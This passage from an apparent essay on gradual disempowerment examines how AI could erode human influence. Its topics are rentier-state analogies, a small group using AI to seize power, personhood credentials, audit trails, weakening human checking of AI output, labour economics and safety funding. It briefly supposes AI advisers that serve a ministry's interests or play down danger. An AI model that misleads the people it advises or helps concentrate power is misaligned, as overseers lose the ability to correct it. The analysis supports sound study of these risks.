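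A finance minister who faced both threats under the second budget would settle with the firm first. The other losses could follow. If the government used the firm's systems to run its tax office and police, officials could no longer slow a harsh policy by refusing to carry it out. If similar systems wrote most of what voters read, voters would find it harder to agree that anything was wrong.

*Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that models process), compares such a country to a rentier state. A rentier state lives on income from a resource such as oil, so it has less reason to attend to its citizens. The paper's examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman.

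The comparison holds better for political influence than for living standards. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens through public jobs and subsidies, but the citizens cannot vote out their rulers. A state funded by AI revenue might likewise provide well for its citizens without giving them a say in how they are governed.

Oil does not always have this effect. Norway had had universal suffrage for more than fifty years when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it is still a democracy. It saves the state's oil income in a fund and limits how much the government may spend each year. Botswana has depended on diamonds but has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and its voters removed the governing party in 2024. Venezuela depended on oil and held competitive elections for about four decades, but its elections then ceased to be competitive. Political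 scientists disagree about how much of these outcomes is due to oil, but Norway's record suggests that a country does better if it has strong institutions before the money arrives.

Norway, however, still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, army and tax office, and their work supports most of the economy outside oil. The Gulf monarchies are closer to the AI case because foreigners without a vote do much of the work there, but their governments still rely on people to police the streets. No oil state has been able to do without human work altogether, so even the democratic ones don't test the full argument.

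The token-tax proposal calls for legislation before governments lose the incentive to pass it. But such a tax would make the state more dependent on AI firms, unless a rule commits the money to citizens. Even then, a later government can change the rule. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half.

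### Votes, property and good advice

In a podcast interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Wiblin objected that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this objection, arguing that people's wages would disappear, but income from capital would still belong to its owners, and AI advisers could invest it as well as anyone. If AI systems earned wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments could tax whatever was left. If people held most of the money, they would also decide which culture sells.

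One reply is that legal ownership can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the monarchy lost its power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, not through a gradual change that nobody noticed. A better reply is that people without wages depend more on the state to protect what they own. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, a pensioner who loses their pension may have no other way to support themselves. Most people also own little capital, so the objection applies mainly to those who own a lot.

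Pensioners are also good evidence for a second objection, that votes give people influence even when the state doesn't need their work. Retired people neither work nor fight, and democratic governments spend large sums on them. But most workers expect to retire one day, and many have parents who already have, so pensioners have allies whose work the state does need. A country in which almost nobody worked would be the first to test whether votes are enough on their own. A large majority could still pass a law against a trend it disliked, but it would first have to recognise the trend, which is harder if those who benefit from it own the systems that inform voters.

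Aligned AI systems might give leaders a warning they would otherwise lack. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies are unlikely to compete until they have lost all power if truthful, very capable AI advisers are telling them where this leads. Because these leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, each could make cooperation worthwhile for the others.

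Even if a warning convinces leaders that everyone should slow down, they may still disagree about who should give up more. It also matters whose interests an AI adviser serves. A ministry's AI system could recommend whatever protects the ministry's budget and reputation, while the minister approves its recommendations without shaping them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself sketches a future in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. In that future, these people treat warnings from the few who use truthful systems as attacks on their status.

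The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI systems would be bad at all, since well-aligned systems might be wiser and less selfish than politicians. Those qualities may be a reason to accept the systems' advice, but coexistence requires people to keep a say over their future, so they must be able to reject that advice.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that would slow it, so they show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect to lose their influence may likewise organise, strike or riot long before they have lost it, which could produce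 a sudden social crisis instead of a slow decline. The historical examples support the claim that people resist, but they come from periods when employers and armies needed those resisting. Opposition would therefore have to succeed early, while people are still needed.

Together, the objections are reasons to think it less likely that everyone loses power and more likely that a minority keeps it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that if technical alignment were solved, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For people outside the minority, though, extreme concentration of power would differ little from the disempowerment of all humans.

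### When a small group seizes power

A small group could also take power deliberately. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could have AI systems arrest members of parliament if soldiers refused to. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that such a group would probably use its lead in AI to secure its position, so the harm could last a very long time. A gradual loss doesn't require anyone to break a law or want the result. Elections might continue in both cases, so it would be difficult to tell from outside which had happened.

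The remedies can conflict. Since competition drives the gradual loss, one remedy is an authority strong enough to restrain every competitor. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an online discussion, includes the argument that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would not help, because teams that started out powerful and acted recklessly would pull ahead. On this view, only a ban imposed by a government, or by a dominant AI system or coalition with good values, would work. But a would-be dictator would gain most by capturing a body able to enforce such a ban.

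One way to guard against a seizure of power is to give many groups capable AI, so that none has a decisive lead. But this adds competitors, each with a reason to replace people with AI before the others do.

Some measures avoid this conflict. Courts, legislatures and investigative journalists could have access to AI as good as the executive's. Governments could also keep people in the posts where a refusal matters most, such as those that authorise an arrest or the use of force. Keeping people in these posts would make a state slower than its rivals, so governments might need to agree to do it jointly.

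The two dangers also differ in urgency. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most work on the gradual loss until later, when people will understand it better and have AI systems to help, whereas a coup may leave no time to respond. Waiting is reasonable for problems that stay reversible, but delaying rules about who receives AI revenue is risky because the firms that would oppose them are likely to become more powerful in the meantime.

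### Adapting society to AI

*What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, *Noema* magazine, 2026) calls for "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. A 23-member coalition supported the article's publication.

Weyl and colleagues begin with a recent example of what they see as a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can handle. The United States government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled the models for every customer. The episode also shows that a state could still make a leading AI company obey, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic accounts of lost control.

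Weyl and colleagues expect neglect of institutions to lead to three failures. In "productivity without prosperity", companies reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so most people see little of the gain. In "execution without verification", producing text and code with AI takes almost no effort, but people still have to check them, and organisations automate decisions that nobody can justify. In "capacity without constraint", AI makes states much better at monitoring and enforcement while the safeguards stay as they were. For example, the effort of building a criminal case has given people protection that no law required. A prosecutor with enough staff for 200 cases a year has to drop the weakest. If AI systems could prepare 20,000 cases, the office could pursue every critic of the government on some minor charge.

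Five precedents support the claim that societies can adapt:

- American reformers responded to the industrial monopolies of the late nineteenth century with antitrust law, regulatory agencies, unions and a professional civil service.
- At Bretton Woods, 44 nations created institutions to stabilise the world economy after the Depression and two world wars.
- ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, developed together with an open process for setting technical standards.
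- India built public systems for identity and payments that brought hundreds of millions of people into banking.
- Taiwan used online consultation to find proposals that opposing groups could both accept.

The Taiwanese approach has the most direct evidence. The social network X uses similar logic in Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts when people who usually disagree with each other find a note helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that adding a note roughly halves resharing of a post.

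The precedents are mostly successes, so we can't tell from them how often such efforts fail, though Weyl and colleagues mention the "smart cities" projects of the past decade or so, most of which struggled. Several of the successes followed a crisis, but waiting for another one may not be safe. The American reformers could count on workers whom factories needed, and according to the gradual disempowerment argument, people facing the next crisis may not have that advantage.

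The coalition's twelve "grand challenges" are identification, privacy, the provenance of content, payment for data, cooperation between AI agents, shared understanding, democracy, the workplace, law and liberties, research, education and labour transition. Payment for data bears most directly on whether AI firms still need people. Weyl and colleagues argue that developers already know enough to set prices, because the training mixtures they choose indicate how much each source matters and their scaling laws show how much a model would improve with more data. Collecting societies like those that distribute music royalties could then pay contributors. This would give people bargaining power only while developers can't get equally useful data from AI systems.

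### Proving that someone is a person

A legislator who receives 100,000 messages about a bill can no longer assume that 100,000 people wrote them. A personhood credential would let each sender prove that they are a real person, different from the other senders, without giving a name.

In one possible design, an office checks someone's identity once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone, along with a secret number that never leaves the phone. When the person writes to the legislature, the phone combines the secret number with the name of the legislature's site to produce a code. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the code comes from a valid credential and reveals nothing else. The person always gets the same code on that site, so they cannot sign a petition there twice. They get a different code on every other site, so nobody can use the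 codes to track them across sites.

Weyl and colleagues point out that the components already exist. Websites use zero-knowledge proofs to check ages, and the World Wide Web Consortium has published a standard for portable digital identities. European pilot schemes use that standard for educational and medical credentials. These examples show that the technology works, but Weyl and colleagues cite no trial of whether it makes public consultation more honest.

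India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, which covers more than 1.3 billion people, shows the danger of making one identity system the only way to get public services. Weyl and colleagues report that failed identity checks have cost people food rations and pensions, and that low-caste, tribal and migrant communities have suffered most. At that scale, an error rate of one in a thousand would shut out 1.3 million people. A government that issued the credentials could also refuse them to its opponents. Weyl and colleagues would spread this power by letting people already trusted in a system vouch for newcomers, but that would disadvantage people with few connections, and fraudsters could vouch for one another.

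A credential also can't prove that its holder wrote the message. People could rent theirs to a campaign or let an AI agent use it. The scheme would still stop a single company from posing as a million citizens, because it would limit each person to one voice.

### Keeping a record of automated decisions

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits. A permanent audit trail would record, for every case, the system's version, the information it used, its recommendation, the official who approved it and the reason the agency gave. Someone whose claim failed could find out whether the system had used an old medical report, and a legislature could see whether officials ever disagreed with the system.

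Software can make the record hard to change by computing a short fingerprint of each entry and including it in the next. If an official altered an entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in the next entry, and the official would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. A court or legislature that regularly received a copy of the latest fingerprint could detect even that rewrite.

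Auditors could estimate the agency's error rate from a small part of the record. If the agency makes 2 million decisions a year and 5 per cent are wrong, a random sample of 2,000 would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate. But the auditors would find only about 100 of the 100,000 people the agency had wronged. The trail can therefore expose a bad system, but it does not replace individual appeals. Weyl and colleagues also propose public legal AI models to help citizens contest decisions quickly and cheaply.

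They mention VeriTrail, a tool that traces an AI system's claims back to its sources to find where errors probably entered, but they give no results from government agencies that keep such records. Such tools help only if the record is truthful. A fingerprint shows that nobody has changed an entry, not that the entry is true. The record would show an official who approves 400 recommendations a day as having considered each one. The stated reason for a recommendation might also have little to do with what produced it, since a model can write a plausible explanation afterward. Finally, the trail would be a detailed file on every claimant, which the same government could misuse.

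### Analysts who work for the legislature

A parliament that depends on ministries for its information cannot easily question what they do. The United States Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts studied technical subjects at the request of its committees, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Weyl and colleagues give this as an example of how legislatures have lost analytical capacity, and want them to rebuild it with AI's help.

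If a ministry proposed an automated system for finding tax fraud, for instance, the legislature's analysts could run it on old cases with known outcomes and count how many honest taxpayers it accused. They could then draft limits on its use before the vote. They would need a computing budget that the ministry did not control and the legal right to see the ministry's data.

The Office of Technology Assessment lasted more than twenty years, so a legislature can maintain such a body. Its record doesn't show how much the body would improve decisions about AI, and Weyl and colleagues offer no estimate. Its closure shows that the legislators who most need independent analysis can vote to abolish the body that provides it. The analysts could also fail less visibly, by relying on the same AI model as the ministry they were checking and so missing the same flaws. Using a different developer's model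 would help a little. Keeping some staff who can do the analysis without any model would help more, although they would be slower.

### What researchers could measure

Researchers could start with public revenue, because governments already publish much of the data. They could track the share that comes from wages, including taxes on what workers spend. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* puts labour's share of GDP at about 55 per cent and argues that if AI makes it fall, economic power will pass to the owners of capital, which is far more concentrated than labour. A fall in the revenue share would need careful interpretation, because AI could be replacing workers or a government could have raised taxes on companies, which voters may have asked for.

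Counting the decisions that citizens can appeal to a person would show how widely the legal right applies, but that right may be worth little in practice. Auditors could test how well appeals work by submitting fictional claims that the system wrongly refuses, appealing every refusal, and counting how many the human reviewers correct. If 90 per cent of decisions carry a right of appeal and reviewers correct 30 per cent of these errors, appeals would fix only about 27 per cent of mistakes even if everyone appealed. A ministry could test its dependence on a supplier by switching off the supplier's system for a week and recording which services stop.

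Other researchers are looking for a general measure of a person's power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyses how an AI adviser can erode the power of the person it advises, compares several candidates. One, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It depends on which goals the researcher considers likely, and it does not distinguish control from luck. A citizen whom an oil state treats generously whatever they do would score highly despite being unable to change anything. Another, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. In a simple case without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the person can bring about, so someone who can choose among eight futures has three bits of empowerment. This avoids the problem of luck but does not account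 for whether the person wants any of those futures.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use language models, and distinguishes it from mere deference to the models. It also suggests how small effects could add up. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and their work expresses values they would not have chosen on their own, those values could spread through the economy. Researchers could test this by giving the same task, such as drafting a housing policy, to people with and without AI, and asking independent judges which priorities each draft reflects. They would need to repeat the test over several years, because a single comparison couldn't show drift.

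Duvenaud told Wiblin that this research is still in its "beta" stage. One current project, a Gradual Disempowerment Index, is intended to track how much agency people are losing. Its designers will have to decide how to weigh a fall in labour's share of revenue against, say, an improvement in appeals. The index would be most useful if they also announced in advance what reading should worry people, since a government could otherwise find an innocent explanation for each year's decline.

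## What people would still do

If institutions come to need less human work, people's place alongside more capable systems will depend partly on which roles they still have. In a hospital, the radiologist who reads a scan is a producer, and a colleague who rereads it is a checker. The patient who chooses surgery over waiting is a decision-maker, and also the person their work is meant to help.

A producer can be worse than an AI system if they are cheaper. A checker can also be worse at the job, as long as they can recognise a bad result. A decision-maker needs to know what they want and be able to refuse. Patients routinely choose well among treatments that only a surgeon could carry out, although a patient who doesn't understand the options isn't really deciding. A person whom others work for needs no skill, but depends on those others continuing to care, or on having enough political power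 to make them.

### Working with a stronger system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the common assumption that a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

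| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people, but that adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better on its own. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations they studied. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

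One study used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People scored 55 per cent on the reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On the birds they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with help. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. In both tasks, then, choosing well between the two answers could have beaten either alone, but only the people who were good at the task could tell which to believe.

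Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing among fixed options, though the gain in creative tasks (*g* = 0.19) could have been due to chance. The experiments used AI models that are now outdated and left out jobs that neither people nor AI could do alone. Their results also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

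Later medical studies show a similar split. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. Cancers that were diagnosed between screenings did not become more common.

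Sánchez's explanation is that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the earlier finding about debate and proofs that a weaker judge can oversee a stronger system when checking the work is much easier than doing it.

### Learning from AlphaZero

People could remain useful checkers for longer if they learned from AI systems. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that could explain why it preferred one sequence of moves to another. They kept only patterns that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped a second AI system play better in relevant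 positions after learning them.

The researchers turned the surviving patterns into puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters. In one position, most strong players would keep attacking on the king's side, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare play on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four grandmasters found more of its moves than before. A before-and-after comparison of four people can't show how much of the improvement came from practice with the puzzles, but it does suggest that people can learn some of a far more capable system's strategies, at least if they are exceptional players of a game with clear rules.

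Chess and Go show that people can keep enjoying and improving at games that machines play better. Chess tournaments ban computer help during games, and spectators follow them to see people compete. But a company pays for a tax return to get correct figures, not to watch an accountant work. Being outclassed can also matter to players. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

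### Losing skill through disuse

A checker who relies on an AI system may lose the ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

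The centres did not introduce AI at random, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

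| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors, because the lower end of its confidence interval corresponds to a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

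The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the loss may be temporary. If they are right, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but had not forgotten how to find adenomas, and a hospital that withdrew the software could expect its doctors to recover.

Trainees may even benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though it studied only six doctors. We can't conclude much from any of this about people who hand over a whole task, because in colonoscopy the doctor still steers the instrument and examines whatever the software marks.

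### More work than people can check

Even skilled checkers can review only a limited amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

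Some of that increase came from changes across the whole company. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers in the same months, and estimated the gain linked to AI at 1.46 times. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The typical request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra requests did not come only from splitting old work into smaller pieces.

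The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68 per cent of requests, down from 89 per cent, and wrote comments on 21 per cent, down from about 39 per cent. For every 100 requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose from roughly 11 to about 99. The number with written human comments also rose, from 39 to around 65, but more slowly than the number of requests. AI reviewers filled the gap, covering 84 per cent of requests by the end.

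Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. These measures of quality would miss flaws that surface later or make the program harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a related pattern in open-source software, where most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from people who were not responsible for the code went through faster than those from core members.

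In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect human checking to become the scarce input across the economy. Computing keeps making work cheaper to automate, but checking the results takes human time, which is limited. They consider work most dangerous when it is cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

A firm may leave an AI system's work unchecked even when checking it would lower the total cost to the firm and its customers. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract for $1, a lawyer charges $300 to check it, and 2 per cent of drafts contain a mistake that costs $20,000. If the lawyer catches every mistake, a checked contract costs $301 in total, while an unchecked one costs $401 on average. But if customers bear three-quarters of the damage, the unchecked contract costs the firm only $101 on average. Making the firm pay for the whole loss would give it a reason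 to hire the lawyer.

Catalini and colleagues also think the supply of human checkers will shrink. Junior lawyers learn to spot bad contracts by drafting ordinary ones, so a firm that automates the drafting stops producing the experts it will need later. Meanwhile, senior staff help train their replacements by turning what they know into data. Replacing human checkers with AI reviewers could give false confidence because of the shared blind spots described earlier.

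This argument comes from a theoretical model, and checking need not always take so much human time. A test suite or a formal proof can replace many hours of reading, and a firm could pay juniors to practise on cases that AI has already handled. The software company's experience fits the prediction that human checking falls behind, but its error measures have stayed stable and don't yet show the hidden damage that Catalini and colleagues expect.

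### Approvers in name only

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to approve its decisions. Whether this reduces mistakes depends on how many errors the person catches and how many correct decisions they overturn. For example, an approver might catch 30 per cent of a system's errors and wrongly overturn 1 per cent of its correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions without an approver | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors with an approver |
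|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 100 | 107 |

The approver is equally skilled in every row, but improves the weak system and makes the strong ones worse. This is one possible cause of the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. An approver who accepts everything avoids this harm but adds nothing, and managers may skip other tests because a person has signed off.

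Approvers are also likely to miss errors when the system sounds authoritative. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the right rating 46 per cent of the time, down from 82 per cent, and inexperienced readers 20 per cent, down from 80. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists are misled in hospitals. In another trial, doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a model gave them bad advice.

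People who see one case at a time can't detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers tested it. They found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. A doctor who dismissed a false alarm was right about that patient but had no way to discover the overall rate of false alarms.

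Human approval makes more sense where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In the middle row, the approver catches 30 errors and creates 99. If each error caught would have killed someone and each new one only delays a treatment by a day, the approver is well worth having. The approver needs enough time, information that didn't come from the system, and the freedom to refuse without risking their job. An employer could test whether approvers are checking by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many they catch.

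### What human work would be worth

Catalini and colleagues assume that people remain better than AI at some kinds of checking. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what happens when people lose even that advantage. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the supply of computing power will grow without limit.

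He divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, and "supplementary" work, which he suggests may include hospitality, literature and academic economics. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but not without more bottleneck work, unless bottleneck work becomes ever more expensive. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work may be done only by people.

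As with the cook in the earlier example, the cost of having an AI system do the work then limits a person's wage. If reproducing an hour of a plumber's work takes computing that could otherwise produce $60 worth of goods, the limit is $60, and it stays there even if the economy grows a hundredfold. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the amount it would take to reproduce everything people do, and *A* is the output from each unit. Labour's share of income is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). It falls towards zero because *Q* keeps growing while *H* does not.

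Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these rough figures, with 8 billion people, *H* would be 80,000 to 8 million times today's *Q*, so if AGI arrived tomorrow, people would still earn nearly all income. Their share would fall to half after computing had doubled 16 to 23 times. This assumes that reproducing a person's work takes as much computing as a brain performs, which could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

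Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's work as the idea that most jobs are not important enough to automate. This is less reassuring than it may sound. In the model, the work is not automated because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using computers. Comparative advantage does not prevent these low wages, just as it did not prevent the cook's.

Restrepo nevertheless expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI. The cook fared worse because copies of the AI system became ever cheaper to run. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant level, because additional computing can always be put to equally productive use. The model has no fixed input such as land. If land were scarce, each additional unit of computing would produce less, and wages tied to its value would fall too.

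### Work that people want done by people

One objection is that some work needs a human being. Restrepo replies that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, has perfect knowledge of its patient and is always available, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human instead. This reply is strong for treatment, because most patients mainly want to get better. It is weaker where the person is part of what people want. A world chess championship between stronger computer players would be a different event, and a recording does not replace a friend who comes to a funeral.

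If no amount of computing can substitute for such work, Restrepo's first assumption fails. Wages then depend on how people spend as they grow richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and spends 20 of it on work that only people can do. If output grows to 1,000 and people still spend a fifth of it on that work, those workers receive 200. If people want only the same concerts and dinners at the same prices, the workers still receive 20, and their share of output falls to 2 per cent.

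Demand for human work also has to come from people with money. If most income goes to the owners of computing, everyone else may depend on a small group's taste for human waiters and musicians. If ownership were spread more evenly, more people could pay for human work, and people would rely less on wages because they would have other income. Researchers could learn something about future demand by offering customers identical services from people and machines and recording how the premium for human work changes as the machines improve.

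### Purpose and status without a job

Income would not replace everything people get from work. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had much more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books, and the men walked slowly and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity, whether or not they enjoy it. The villagers were very poor, so we can't tell from the study how they would have lived with a good income.

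Using German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed little change on average. This suggests that much of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect, and that people without jobs might be less unhappy if nobody expected adults to work.

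Retired people can still look back on a career, however, and they live among others who work. Trials of guaranteed income have the same limitation, because the participants' neighbours still have jobs. These trials can show how someone copes without having to work, but not how a twenty-year-old would earn respect in a town where nobody has to work. Chess players earn respect by ranking themselves against one another and leaving computers out. That works for people who like competition and are good at something, but researchers know much less about what would work for everyone else.

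## How much money and effort the research receives

Hinton guessed that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer, Malay Mail reported, but he did not specify what he was counting. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) cites a projection of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026, one per cent of which is about $25 billion. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), and one per cent of that is about $192 million.

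Deciding what counts as safety funding is just as hard. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company says it will advance capability while keeping safety ahead. Whether its money counts as safety funding greatly changes the total, because $8 billion is more than four times what philanthropists are likely to give the whole field in 2026. Most of it is probably paying for work that is both safety and capability research.

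### What philanthropists give

Philanthropic grants are the easiest part to count because many funders publish them. The figures below are estimates in millions of dollars, based on public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
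| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

Including smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Some of these numbers are better supported by the funders' publications than others. Coefficient's public lists show 226 relevant grants in 2025, but the $400 million leaves out any it did not publish. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. The 2026 estimate doubles that increase, so it could be far too high if a few large gifts came early in the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants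 and planned to give $1 billion to all causes in 2026. The $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to what the foundation calls AI resilience, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure for 2025 is slightly too high as a measure of AI funding, because it covers all 89 organisations the fund supported that year. About $29 million went to AI, according to a separate breakdown, and most of the rest went to biosecurity.

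Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to other funders, which then make their own grants. Adding up what researchers receive would avoid this but would miss any grant that a recipient did not announce. Combining the two totals would also count some money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, so part of its $30 million is already in the table.

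### What to compare the grants with

The Financial Times counted about $725 billion in capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Set against that, the expected grants come to

$1.8 billion / $725 billion ≈ 0.25 per cent.

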